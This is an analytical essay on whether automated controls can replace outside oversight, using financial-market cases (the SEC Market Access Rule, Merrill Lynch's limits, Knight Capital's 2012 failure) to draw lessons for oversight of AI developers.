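# Can built-in guardrails replace outside oversight of AI developers? Evidence from automated controls in finance

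## What built-in guardrails and outside oversight each do

Banks, brokers and trading firms run software that checks their actions as they take them. When a trader or a trading program sends an order to buy shares, a filter inside the firm's system compares the order's price and size with limits the firm has chosen, then passes the order to the market or stops it. Public authorities inspect the same firms from outside, demand changes and punish failures. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, also put automated filters in and around their products, while governments argue over how much outside checking to add. Finance offers evidence on whether good guardrails could replace that outside checking, because it has had both for years. US law has required brokers to run such filters since 2011.

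The evidence suggests that built-in guardrails can partly replace outside oversight. Software has taken over the job of stopping bad orders in time, which no inspector could do. It is a poor substitute for outsiders in judging whether a limit is sensible, finding out whether a control works, or holding a person to account after it fails. Knight Capital, an American broker, had limits in 2012, but nobody had connected them to the orders that nearly ruined it. However, outside supervisors arrive late, see a fraction of firms and sometimes miss what they came to find, so there is real room for argument about how much of their work to keep and who should do it.

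### Controls and checks inside the firm

A built-in control, or guardrail, is an automated check inside a firm's own system that blocks, limits or flags an action. A common example in trading is the pre-trade limit, which checks an order before it reaches the market. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2010) required brokers to use such limits, it described a typical error that they prevent, in which a trader means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000. A filter that compares the order's price with the current quote rejects the order.

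A hard block stops an action outright, such as an order for ten times the firm's maximum value. A soft block is a warning that appears as an order nears the limit, and the trader can dismiss it. EU firms that trade by algorithm must have hard blocks, but soft blocks are optional. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the European Union's markets authority, does not count a block as hard if a trader or trading desk can override it. Traders must also not be able to avoid a hard block by splitting a large order into small ones. For soft blocks, ESMA recommends requiring the trader to do something deliberate to proceed, such as typing the order in again.

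Firms also report in writing on their own controls. A self-assessment is a firm's written review of whether its controls meet the rules. An algorithmic trading firm in the EU writes one every year, and ESMA expects it to state, for each article of the technical standard, whether the firm thinks it complies. An attestation is a signed statement by a senior person that a control works or that the firm has fixed a fault. The chief executive of a US broker signs one each year about the firm's pre-trade controls.

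Attestations differ a good deal in what they prove. The Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator, describes four kinds that it requests from senior managers, and only the fourth comes with evidence. A manager may promise to report if a risk changes, to fix a problem by a certain date, to fix it and later confirm the fix, or to fix it and then supply verification that the risk has gone.

### Checks from outside

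Outside oversight means any check by people the firm does not employ or command. In supervision, a public authority continually inspects a firm and can demand information and changes. For the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), supervisors read ten trading firms' self-assessments, asked for more data, held meetings and gave each firm individual feedback. They then asked two of the firms for attestations, according to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request.

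Enforcement begins when an authority punishes a breach, for example by fining a broker whose filter let through orders it should have stopped. According to The 40 Act Blog, a legal blog, the SEC brought 456 enforcement actions in the year to September 2025, for matters ranging from Ponzi schemes to market manipulation.

In an outside audit, an independent examiner checks a firm's claims against a stated standard, using evidence that the public cannot see. Some of the ten firms in the FCA's review had brought in external auditors to examine their self-assessments, and often learned of things they needed to fix. Access to confidential material separates an audit from the tests that anyone can run on a public product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes that access central to its proposal for AI developers, under which auditors would see model internals and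 governance records and interview staff.

### Four jobs

The word "oversight" covers four different jobs: stopping a bad action in time, setting the limit, checking that the control works, and holding someone accountable for failure.

Software has to stop malfunctioning algorithms because human supervisors, whether they work for the firm or the state, are too slow. In 2010, the SEC gave the example of an algorithm that malfunctions and keeps repeating an order for 300 shares at $20, worth $6,000. Fast algorithms could already place 1,000 orders a second, so if people took two minutes to notice, the algorithm would have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The SEC concluded that financial limits must work automatically, before an order goes to the exchange. Software's speed helps only when the fault is visible in the order itself, as a wild price, an outsized quantity or a repeat. Manipulation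 tends to appear as a pattern across many trades, and the SEC let firms look for it afterwards.

A program applies whatever limit someone gives it, and setting that limit means weighing the firm's business against other people's safety. US and EU rules both leave the choice largely to the firm. ESMA lets firms set hard blocks at their discretion, based on the risk they want to run, so long as risk managers and compliance staff take part alongside the traders. This discretion makes sense because, as the SEC observed, a broker for retail clients may well need different controls from one that serves high-frequency traders, and the broker knows its own clients best. It is also a concern, because a firm that sets a tight limit loses trades, while part of the risk from a loose limit falls on everyone else in the market.

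Commercial pressure can shape the test a guardrail uses as well as the numerical limit it applies. Hyannis Port Research's *Comment Letter and Petition for Suspension and Disapproval* (2023) objected to a plan by four exchanges in the New York Stock Exchange group to offer brokers new pre-trade checks. The company complained that the exchanges, to save time, had reduced a test for duplicate orders to a count of buy or sell orders within an interval. If an algorithm malfunctioned in two different shares at once, the company wrote, the test would fail and the orders would keep flowing. Tracking each share separately would have caught the fault but taken several microseconds. Hyannis Port Research sells a rival product, so its criticism deserves some suspicion. But the trade-off it describes is plausible, and somebody has to decide how much delay to accept for a better test.

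Self-assessment has drawn the most criticism as a way of checking that a control works. Brundage and colleagues give two reasons to doubt a developer's review of its own systems: the people who built a system may not foresee its dangers, and deadlines put pressure on safety staff to narrow their tests or sign off early. The SEC reasoned similarly that a hedge fund trading through a broker may not run the broker's filter on its own orders, because the fund would then be "policing itself". The broker also may not simply take another firm's word that controls are in place. But when a broker trades with its own money, the SEC lets it run the filter on itself and review the filter itself, and examiners read the records later. The best argument for letting insiders review a system first is that they know it better than outsiders do.

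Only a person or company with something to lose can be made to answer for a failure. ESMA therefore holds the trading firm responsible even when it buys its algorithms from a supplier, and an older FCA letter describes the attestation as a way to get a personal commitment from an individual at the firm. People disagree about how much a public authority is needed to hold firms accountable. A broker whose filter fails may lose its own money within minutes, a harsher penalty than many fines, and its clients can sue or leave. But the losses can also fall on people who have no contract with the broker and may never learn what went wrong.

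### The case for replacement

The strongest case for replacing outside oversight with built-in guardrails starts with speed. Hyannis Port Research quotes the New York exchanges' estimate that their old and new checks together would add "significantly less than one microsecond" to an order. Coverage is also complete, at least on paper, because ESMA expects an algorithmic trading firm to check every order it sends to a trading venue, however small. A program also runs each check the same way throughout the day.

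Automated controls cost a broker little per order. The SEC estimated in 2010 that a broker would spend an average of $51,000 to build or upgrade its controls and about $47,000 a year to maintain them. Industry commenters thought these estimates were far too low, and one said suitable systems would cost more than $2 million a year. Even at $2 million, a broker that sends a million orders each trading day would pay less than one cent per order.

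Outside inspection looks weak by comparison. The FCA's 2025 review of trading algorithms covered ten firms and came seven years after its previous one. The SEC oversees about 40,000 entities, including 3,200 broker-dealers, according to the SEC Office of the Inspector General's *Statement on the SEC’s Management and Performance Challenges* (2025). In fiscal 2023, SEC examiners reached about 15 percent of investment advisers and no more than half of broker-dealers, according to Private Funds CFO's *SEC: Private funds’ assets exceed banks’*.

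The SEC's capacity has shrunk since then. About 12 percent of its staff left through voluntary departure programmes in fiscal 2025, according to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) notes that the SEC predicted a significant decline in the share of firms it would examine. The agency also brought 456 enforcement actions in fiscal 2025, down from the 583 that Insurance Journal's *SEC Enforcement Activity Drops Dramatically as Agency ‘Resets’* (2026) reports for the year before. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, called this a deliberate move away from volume and towards the most harmful misconduct, so the drop alone does not measure how well the agency works. But it does show that the amount of outside oversight can change substantially within a year while the rules for firms stay the same.

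However, this comparison overlooks that supervisors examine the filter itself rather than individual orders. If a firm sets its limit ten times too high, the filter applies the wrong limit to every order, and running more checks will not reveal the error, but a competent inspector might find it in a single visit. The slowness of inspections is therefore a strong reason not to rely on them to stop bad orders, but a much weaker reason not to use them to check controls. With a visit only every seven years, a fault in the controls could still go unnoticed for a long time.

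### Three versions of the claim

"Guardrails can replace oversight" can mean at least three things, and evidence against one of them may leave another standing.

The strongest form of the claim is that a firm with good controls needs no outside check at all. Its supporters have to show that firms find and fix their own gaps before serious harm occurs, and that they would do so even if they didn't expect an inspection. The second point is hard to show with evidence from finance, because financial firms have nearly always faced the prospect of inspection.

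A more moderate view is that someone from outside should examine developers, but that a privately hired auditor is enough. Private auditors can recruit specialists, and firms may show them secrets that they would not publish. But the firm being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to observe cooling-off periods when they move between industry and audit work. They also want terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and a body to audit the auditors, with final government approval of its standards. They favour private audits, partly because governments may lack the expertise and agility to do the work alone, but they write that auditing complements regulation and does not replace it.

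The most modest version keeps the public supervisor but asks it to supervise more lightly where controls are good. The FCA already does something like this. It says that it uses attestations to make senior people accountable for required repairs, "often without our ongoing regulatory involvement". This version is the easiest to defend, but somebody must first establish that the controls are good. Testing a firm's filter gives a supervisor a reason to trust it and step back, whereas a supervisor who steps back for lack of staff has learned nothing about the filter, even if the firm notices no difference. Which of these positions AI companies hold is a separate question that involves the White House accord of 2026 and the laws that require audits.

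### Five questions for every case

Cases from banking, share trading and AI differ in size and in the kind of fault, so comparing them requires asking the same questions about each.

1. What did the control stop? Successes are hard to count, because a blocked order seldom leaves a public trace while a failure may produce a long official notice. The published record therefore makes controls look worse than they are.
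2. What did it miss? A limit at the wrong level, a warning that someone dismissed and a filter that never saw the order are different faults, and they need different repairs.
3. Who found the gap? It might have been the firm's own staff, an auditor, a supervisor, or the market on the day the losses appeared. The boldest version of the claim needs the answer to be staff, and early.
4. What did outsiders add? They may have required the control before anything went wrong, discovered the fault, forced a repair or punished the firm. Only some of these contributions need a public authority.
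5. Where did outsiders fail? A supervisor may have come too late, accepted a firm's paperwork without testing the control behind it, or lacked the power or the staff to act on a known weakness.

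## The US Market Access Rule: pre-trade limits required by law

Only registered brokers can be members of an American stock exchange, so a hedge fund must trade there through one. Each broker sends orders under an identifying code, and the exchange holds the broker responsible for every trade under that code. Before 2011, some brokers lent their codes to customers and let the customers' computers connect directly to the exchange, which was called sponsored access. Traders called it "naked" access if nobody checked the orders before they reached the exchange.

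### Why the SEC ended naked access

Customers liked sponsored access because it was fast, kept their strategies hidden from the broker and lowered their commissions. A broker that pooled several customers' trades under one code could also earn volume discounts from the exchange. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the release that adopted the new rule, cites an estimate by the research firm Aite Group that naked access made up 38 percent of daily US share trading. Lime Brokerage, which wrote to the SEC about the danger, cited estimates from 10 to 38 percent, a range so wide that probably nobody knew the true figure.

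The SEC also listed accidents. In September 2008, one firm's mistaken orders drove Google's shares down by as much as 93 percent. A year later, Southwest Securities announced a quarterly loss of $6.3 million after another broker that traded through it far exceeded its credit limits. In January 2010, erroneous trades drove shares in the chip designer Rambus down about 35 percent. The SEC proposed its rule that month, and when it adopted the rule in November, it cited the market-wide crash of May 2010 as a further warning. It did not blame naked access for every accident, and it applied the rule to brokers' own trading as well as their customers'.

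Legal liability alone had not persuaded every broker to install a filter. Brokers were already legally responsible for everything that customers did under their codes, yet some ran no checks and took the customer's word that controls were in place. The SEC saw competition as part of the problem, because some brokers that had refused to offer naked access on account of the risk might have had to offer it to keep their customers. The SEC also believed that most brokers already had some pre-trade controls, so the rule mainly affected the minority that had none.

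The Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) covers shares, options, bonds and other securities traded on exchanges and on alternative trading systems, which are trading venues not registered as exchanges. Brokers had to comply from July 2011.

### One order through the checks

Suppose a hedge fund asks its broker to buy 2,000 shares at $40. A filter might first check that the order comes from a person and an account the broker has approved, though the rule does not set a sequence for the tests. The SEC expects brokers to support this test with ordinary security measures, such as vetting users, verifying their identity and keeping the equipment in a safe place.

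The software next checks whether this customer may trade this security. For example, a broker that is not qualified to trade options must automatically block options orders. The software must also enforce other legal conditions that a broker can only meet before the trade, such as the ban on trading a share that the exchange has halted.

The broker's system then tests the order for mistakes. The price test compares $40 with the current quote, and would reject the order if the fund had typed $400. The size test compares 2,000 shares, or their $80,000 value, with the broker's limit for a single order. The duplicate test checks for signs that the fund has sent the same order twice. This test is harder to design because a customer may have good reason to send several similar orders in a row. After brokers raised this problem, the SEC told them to consider the type of customer and its past trading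 when setting the test.

The last test adds the order to the rest of the fund's exposure. The broker must set a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for its own trading. If the fund has a limit of $1 million and has used $950,000 of it, the software rejects the $80,000 order. The SEC requires brokers to count orders when they enter the market, rather than after they trade, because exposure can build up too fast. A broker may divide the $1 million among five exchanges, at $200,000 each, but it then can't move unused credit from one exchange to another, even if the fund has used nothing at the other four.

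An order goes to the market only if it passes every test. When the order trades, the broker's surveillance staff must receive a report immediately.

Many firms add two controls that the rule does not name. A message-rate limit caps how many orders a customer can send in a given time. A kill switch immediately cancels open orders and blocks new ones. The NYSE includes both in the risk controls it provides on its markets. The rule comes close to requiring a rate limit, because brokers must catch excessive orders "over a short period of time" as well as one by one. The SEC described its list of required controls as a baseline and left brokers free to go further.

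### A runaway algorithm and two limits

In the SEC's example, a malfunctioning algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, placing $720 million of orders in two minutes. None of the 120,000 orders looks odd, because each has a normal price and a small quantity. Catching the malfunction therefore depends heavily on the last test.

Suppose two brokers face this algorithm with different total limits, both invented for this example. The first broker sets a limit of $5 million. Its software accepts 833 orders and rejects the next one, less than a second after the fault begins. The second broker sets a limit of $1 billion, which the algorithm would need 167 seconds to reach. Its software checks all 120,000 orders correctly and accepts them all.

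| Check | Does the rule name it? | Would it stop the runaway algorithm? |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised user | Yes | No, because the broker has approved the user |
| Restricted securities | Yes | No, if the customer may trade the share |
| Price range | Yes | No, if $20 is close to the current quote |
| Order size | Yes | No, because each order is only 300 shares |
| Duplicates | Yes | Yes, if the test recognises the repeats |
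| Total credit or capital | Yes | At $5 million, in under a second; at $1 billion, not within two minutes |
| Message rate | No | Yes, if the cap is below 1,000 orders a second |
| Kill switch | No | Only once a person or program triggers it |

The way a broker counts orders can also loosen a limit. Some trading strategies cancel most of their orders before they trade, so counting every order in full would greatly overstate the risk. The SEC therefore lets brokers count orders at a discount if a reasonable model supports it, and expects them to keep checking the model's accuracy. Suppose the first broker counts each order at 5 percent of its value, because only one in twenty normally trades. Its $5 million limit would then stop the algorithm only after almost 17 seconds and $100 million of orders. If the fault also caused far more of the orders to trade than usual, the broker's real exposure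 could be many times its limit.

### Control inside the firm, checks from outside

Some firms that commented on the SEC's proposal wanted the exchanges to run part of the filter, arguing that an exchange could apply the same test to every order on its market. The SEC welcomed exchanges' tools as an addition but made the broker responsible for having adequate controls. The filter must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", which means the broker's staff must be able to watch it in real time and only they may decide to change its settings.

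A broker can still buy the software and pay another company to maintain it. The supplier must be independent of the customer whose orders the software will check, and the broker must investigate whether the product works, even if the supplier is an exchange. The SEC allows one exception to exclusive control, which applies when a customer is itself a registered broker and knows the final investor better. The first broker can then assign certain legal checks to that customer by written contract, such as monitoring the investor's account for manipulation, but remains responsible if those checks fail.

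Every broker must also review its controls at least once a year, following written procedures, and document the review. The chief executive then certifies that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. Some commenters wanted to let a chief risk officer or an outside firm sign instead, but the SEC required the chief executive's signature because it wanted the most senior management to be responsible. It estimated that the task would take the chief executive five hours a year, with specialists doing most of the work. In that time, a chief executive could question the specialists about their findings but could hardly test a trading system.

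The rule thus makes brokers responsible for running the controls and reviewing them first, and leaves a further check to outsiders. Examiners from the SEC and the industry's self-regulatory bodies can read the description of the controls, the record of each review and the chief executive's certifications. Brokers must keep these documents but do not have to submit them, so a poor review may stay in a firm's files until an examiner asks for it.

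### The industry's objections

Nearly all the commenters supported the aim of the rule, and their complaints were mostly about cost, delay and control.

One commenter expected compliance to cost 10 to 20 times what the SEC had projected, partly because a chief executive who was not a specialist would need a consultant to review the controls, at $500,000 to $1 million a year. The SEC replied that the broker's own compliance staff could do this work, and that its figures were averages, kept low by the many brokers that needed only small changes. It accepted that some brokers would pay much more, and estimated that one building a system from scratch would spend about $270,000 on staff and equipment, more than five times the average. For the whole industry, it forecast costs of about $114 million to start and $113 million a year after that.

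The complaint about delay came mainly from small firms. Some said their trading algorithms would stop making money if each order had to pass through a broker's filter. Others expected small brokers to lose business to large ones that could afford faster connections. The SEC accepted that the rule would slow orders, might reduce trading, and could lead small brokers to merge, but judged that ending unfiltered access was worth it. It also noted that the ban applied to every broker, large or small. This is a strong argument for an outside requirement, because a broker that adds a filter on its own risks losing its fastest customers to brokers without one.

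Large customers, some with sophisticated risk systems of their own, objected to losing control. One commenter feared that a broker's filter would slow customers down and give the broker's own traders an advantage. The SEC let customers add tighter limits, but it did not let brokers rely on tools that a customer had designed or controlled. This may have excluded some good software, but it required the firm legally responsible for the orders to have a working filter of its own.

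### Merrill Lynch's limits

Merrill Lynch, Bank of America's brokerage arm, had the kind of filter that the rule requires. According to *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, a case summary on the legal blog SEC Actions, the firm put its orders through four hard blocks, which checked share quantity, total value, limit price and possible duplication. Senior managers of the business units chose many of the thresholds. In July 2011, most orders from the unit that traded shares for institutions had a limit of between 5 million and 25 million shares per order.

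These limits were far too high. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) gives the example of a stock with a limit of 5 million shares per order, although only about 79,000 shares changed hands on a typical day. A single order could have equalled three months of normal trading without being blocked. The SEC found that Merrill Lynch had disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014.

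The worst known case involved Anadarko Petroleum on May 17, 2013. *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million* (2016), a notice from ICE, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, describes what happened. With less than a minute of trading left, a Merrill Lynch trader entered an order to sell 400,000 shares for the firm's own account, about 12 percent of the stock's average daily volume. The trader feared that part of the order was stuck in the system and entered another for 150,000 shares, with instructions to trade aggressively. By the time both orders had traded, the price had fallen from $90.24 to one cent. According to Fortune (2016), Merrill Lynch's controls would have let through an order for 10 million shares, which is about three days' trading in Anadarko.

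Lower size limits would not have caught every error. The first Anadarko order was a market order, one to sell at whatever price is available, so it had no limit price to check. The second order was for a different quantity, so a simple search for identical orders would have missed it. SEC Actions reports that in September 2012 a trader meant to spread a customer's order for 200,000 shares of Tyco over the day but sent it all at once, and the price rose 4 percent in under two seconds. The quantity was correct and only the timing was wrong. A filter could catch such an error by comparing the order with the number of shares on offer at that moment.

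When Merrill Lynch reviewed its controls, the reviewers confirmed that they were working as expected but did not consider whether such high thresholds could be effective, SEC Actions reports. The controls worked in the narrow sense that the software would have blocked an order for 26 million shares. The SEC found that the firm had also broken the rule on chief executives' certifications in 2013 and 2014. Cadwalader's *SEC Settles Charges With Firm For Market Access Rule Violations* (2016), a law firm's note, adds that Merrill Lynch had failed to set up the required controls for fixed-income securities such as bonds.

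When a firm trades by mistake, it can ask the exchange to cancel the trade. Merrill Lynch made more than 200 such requests between July 2011 and October 2014, which gave outsiders an unusual clue about its controls. According to ICE, the requests made the exchanges concerned about those controls. Merrill Lynch's own reviewers could have counted the same requests. The firm cut some limits from 25 million shares to 50,000 only after the SEC had begun to investigate, which suggests that it could have set lower limits much earlier.

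Trade cancellations may also help explain why Merrill Lynch was slow to act. The exchanges cancelled every Anadarko trade at or below $87.56, so the firm did not have to sell its own shares for a cent. The cancellations protected the market from a false price but also spared Merrill Lynch most of the loss that might have pushed it to fix its limits. The argument that brokers will maintain good filters because errors cost them money is weaker if they can often get the money back.

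Merrill Lynch paid $12.5 million to the SEC and $3 million to the exchanges, without admitting or denying the findings. Fortune reported that the firm believed its controls complied with current rules and regulators' expectations. The SEC's penalty was its largest so far under the rule, slightly more than the $12 million that Knight Capital had paid over its unconnected limits and other breaches. Outside enforcement was slow, however. The exchanges found inadequate controls at various times over more than three years, and the settlement came in September 2016, more than three years after the Anadarko crash.

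### What examiners still find

Nine years after that settlement, brokers were still setting limits too high. The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) lists thresholds that were unreasonable for the firm's business among its findings on the Market Access Rule. FINRA is a private self-regulatory body that examines American brokers, and it had brought the cases against Merrill Lynch on behalf of the six exchanges.

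Other firms could not show why they had chosen their limits. Some lacked adequate procedures for changing limits during the trading day, so staff could raise a customer's limit without approval or leave a temporary increase in place. Some left types of order out of their price checks, including certain orders for the closing auction. Others used a vendor's controls without understanding how they worked, or let a trading venue choose their limits, although the SEC had ruled out both practices in 2010. FINRA also faulted firms that kept no proper record of their annual review, such as a list of the systems they had examined.

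The findings cover message rates, although the rule does not mention them. Some firms ran several control systems and failed to add up a customer's messages across connections and trading venues. A customer could then stay under the cap on each connection while sending far too many messages in total.

FINRA recommends checks that would have exposed Merrill Lynch's problem. It suggests comparing orders with a share's average daily volume and checking whether a limit would stop a large order in a thinly traded share. It also tells firms to test whether their hard blocks trigger. For soft blocks, it recommends that staff record why they released an order and that a supervisor review those reasons separately.

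FINRA does not say how many firms had each fault, so its list cannot show how common the faults are or whether they have become rarer since 2011. Firms that found and fixed their own mistakes might not appear in it. But the list shows that some brokers still needed an outsider to find basic faults 14 years after the rule took effect, despite an annual review and a chief executive's signature.

FINRA is moving certain lower-risk firms from an examination every four years to one every six, while monitoring them in between to see whether they need an earlier visit (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). This is a sensible use of limited staff if the monitoring works. Merrill Lynch's inadequate controls lasted a little over three years, so a similar fault at a smaller broker could begin and end between two visits. Requests to cancel mistaken trades would be worth monitoring because they can reveal a weak filter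 without an inspection.

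## Knight Capital, 2012: limits that were not connected to the orders

Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012, after its software spent 45 minutes making trades that no customer had asked for. Knight handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, much of it for customers of retail brokers such as Fidelity and Vanguard. Merrill Lynch's software enforced limits that were too high to matter. Knight had at least one much tighter limit, of $2 million, but its software kept sending orders after the firm had exceeded it.

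Knight's managers seem to have believed that their controls were good. Six weeks earlier, the chief executive, Thomas Joyce, had told Congress that the firm's data centres were among the largest and most reliable in the industry (*Testimony of Mr. Thomas M. Joyce*, 2012). He also praised the SEC's rules on sponsored access as part of a careful, measured approach.

### How the router lost count

The fullest public account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. Knight sent many of its orders to market through a router, a program that splits a customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. If a customer wants 500 shares, for example, the router might send child orders for 100 shares each. A counter adds 100 each time a child order trades, and the router stops sending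 them when the counter reaches 500.

Power Peg, a function in the router, worked this way until 2003, when Knight stopped using it but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. Power Peg could still send child orders, but it no longer stopped when the customer's order was complete. In the example, it would send a sixth order for 100 shares, then a seventh, and continue until someone stopped it. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customer had received all 500 shares but did not pass this information to the router.

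The defect did no harm for seven years because nothing switched Power Peg on. Then, to prepare for the Retail Liquidity Program, a new system for small investors' orders that the New York Stock Exchange would launch on August 1, 2012, Knight's programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg. They reused its flag, a setting attached to an order that tells the router which function to run. The flag would start the new function on servers with the new code, but it would start Power Peg on any server that still had the old code.

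Knight installed the new code in stages, starting on July 27. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers, and Knight had no procedure that required a second person to check. When the market opened on August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg.

That morning, 212 small customer orders set off millions of child orders and more than 4 million trades, or about 19,000 trades per customer order. The trades covered 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 other companies, and would have to buy them back. Popper (2012) put the cost at about $10 million a minute, based on Knight's first estimate of $440 million. The firm later raised the total to $461.1 million (Wagner, 2012, *Knight Capital's software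 snag causes big 3Q loss*).

### Forty-five minutes without an off switch

People noticed the fault quickly. Silver-Greenberg, Popper and De La Merced report in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* that the New York Stock Exchange contacted Knight within minutes of the 9:30 opening, and that some of Knight's employees sent alarmed messages to their managers. By the third minute, trading in all the exchange's stocks was more than double its recent average. It peaked at 9:58 at six times the normal level.

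Knight left the problem mainly to its technology staff, who searched for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers began to run Power Peg too and sent out even more unintended orders. Removing new code when trouble starts is a normal response, as the web engineer John Allspaw (2013) argues in *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*. Here it made things worse because the previous version was safe only while no order carried the flag.

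Knight could have stopped the false orders by disconnecting the router, even without knowing the cause. Traders at other firms told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that companies like Knight usually had a single command for this, and one said he would have been surprised if stopping the orders had taken even a minute or two. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for handling a serious incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Without that guidance, a technician would have had to decide alone to cut off customers' legitimate orders along with the false ones.

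It is unclear who finally decided to stop the orders. According to a press report quoted on Slashdot, which cited unnamed people, the exchange called Knight several times before deciding to shut the firm off. The SEC wrote only that Knight stopped sending the orders. The need to stop orders quickly is usually the best argument for built-in controls, but if the press report is right, an outsider did this job and took far too long.

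### The controls that did not act

Knight had filters against mistaken orders in its customer interface, its order management system and the system that matched customers' orders inside the firm. All of these filters came before the router. The 212 customer orders were small and genuine, so they passed, and the filters never checked the millions of child orders that the router then created. The SEC suggested a simple check that Knight lacked, which was to compare the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. As Allspaw points out, the SEC's account covers only failures, so it doesn't show how many ordinary mistakes the earlier filters had caught.

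One price check did apply to child orders, and it stopped the router from buying more than 9.5 percent above the best available price or selling more than 9.5 percent below it. But it did not cover orders received before the market opened for the opening auction, which included all 212.

A limit on the firm's total exposure had the best chance of stopping the flood of orders, and the Market Access Rule required one. Knight had no firm-wide limit that could block orders automatically. Some of its trading groups had position limits, but these did not count unfilled orders.

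The unwanted shares went into an internal account called the 33 Account, which temporarily held trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on this account. The morning's purchases and sales left positions worth about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. At the average pace of those 45 minutes, the positions would have passed the limit in less than a second. The router kept sending orders because Knight had not connected the account to any control that could stop it.

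A hard block at $2 million might have caused problems, since trades reached the account from several sources and a harmless mismatch could have halted the firm's business. But even a block at $100 million would have stopped the router after about 41 seconds at the same average pace. Knight also had the necessary technology, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they broke their profit-and-loss limits.

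Knight relied on people watching a monitoring tool called PMON rather than on an automatic block. PMON displayed positions after trades had happened. Senior staff saw a large position building in the 33 Account when the market opened, but PMON sent no alerts and did not display limits, so staff had to remember the account's $2 million limit. PMON also fell behind when trading was heavy, and its figures that morning were inaccurate. Because the account mixed trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the position came from.

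The earliest warnings came at 8:01, before any money was at risk, when an internal system began sending 97 emails to a group of Knight staff that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". A separate batch of orders for pre-market trading had triggered them. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages when they arrived. At Citigroup in 2022, by contrast, a trader saw the warnings and dismissed them. Allspaw asks whether Knight's staff had received these emails before and whether they trusted them, which the SEC did not address. The answer matters because ignoring a message that has never appeared before is much harder to excuse than ignoring one that arrives every morning.

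### What Knight reviewed and what its chief executive signed

Knight reviewed its controls before the rule took effect in July 2011. Compliance, business and technology staff met, listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that the firm complied. According to the SEC, they did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, or that PMON could not stop an order. Merrill Lynch's reviewers also checked only that its controls worked. A review that starts from a list of existing controls can easily overlook a missing one.

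Knight's written description of its controls at first left out the Electronic Trading Group, a major source of its orders, and did not include its lead market making desk until July 2012. For some of the later reviews, some staff thought they had to judge whether the controls were any good, while others thought they only had to confirm that controls existed. The procedure for judging whether the controls were reasonable left out those that reject duplicate orders and those that enforce a total limit for the firm, either of which could have stopped Power Peg.

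Knight had also received a warning. After a weekend disaster recovery test in October 2011, a trading desk kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system to market hours, made it stop quoting prices after a trade, and added a check of the test data to a checklist. These were sensible repairs to one system, but nobody asked whether a different system could send bad orders for a different reason.

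In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate, which stated only that the firm had "processes" in place to comply with the rule. It did not state that Knight's controls complied, which would have been false. The SEC treated the omission as a separate breach, though it accepted that the wording was a drafting error the chief executive had not noticed.

Eight senior employees had supported the chief executive's certification with their own, which contained a similar drafting error, and all of them believed that Knight complied. He also knew that staff were still correcting the written description of the controls. None of the reviews behind these nine signatures had examined whether the router could fail. The attestation therefore recorded what Knight's managers sincerely believed but added no new evidence about the controls.

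### The penalty and the consultant

Knight suffered much more in the market than from the SEC's penalty. The loss would have threatened the firm's survival if investors had not put in $400 million within days, in return for preferred stock convertible into about 267 million shares, according to Knight Capital Group (2012). Getco, a Chicago trading firm, later acquired Knight, as Pfeifer (2013) reports in *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in October 2013, more than 14 months after the failure. The fine was less than 3 percent of the trading loss, and the SEC's settlement with the company imposed no penalty on the chief executive.

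Unlike Merrill Lynch after the Anadarko crash, Knight could not get most of its money back. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of about 148 affected stocks, according to IEEE Spectrum's *“Technology Issue” Roils Stock Market*. Knight wanted more cancellations, but the SEC stuck to its rules, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Better Markets' *Please Tell the Regulators That There Was A Wall St Created Financial* (2012). The threat of losses was not enough to make Knight maintain good controls, because its managers did not know how large the threat was.

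In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10 percent. Some other investors got worse prices than they would otherwise have received, and some got better ones. Days later, the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, said in a statement that trading halts for individual stocks, introduced after the crash of May 2010, had helped limit the damage. These halts operated outside the firm and did not depend on Knight's software.

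The settlement's most useful requirement may have been the independent consultant. Knight had to pay for someone acceptable to the SEC's staff to examine how it developed and installed software, whether its total limits could block orders, and how it responded to incidents. The consultant had to send the report to Knight and the SEC at the same time. Knight could propose alternatives to the recommendations, but if it and the consultant could not agree, it had to follow the consultant's recommendations. The consultant then had to certify that the repairs were in place and report again on how they were working.

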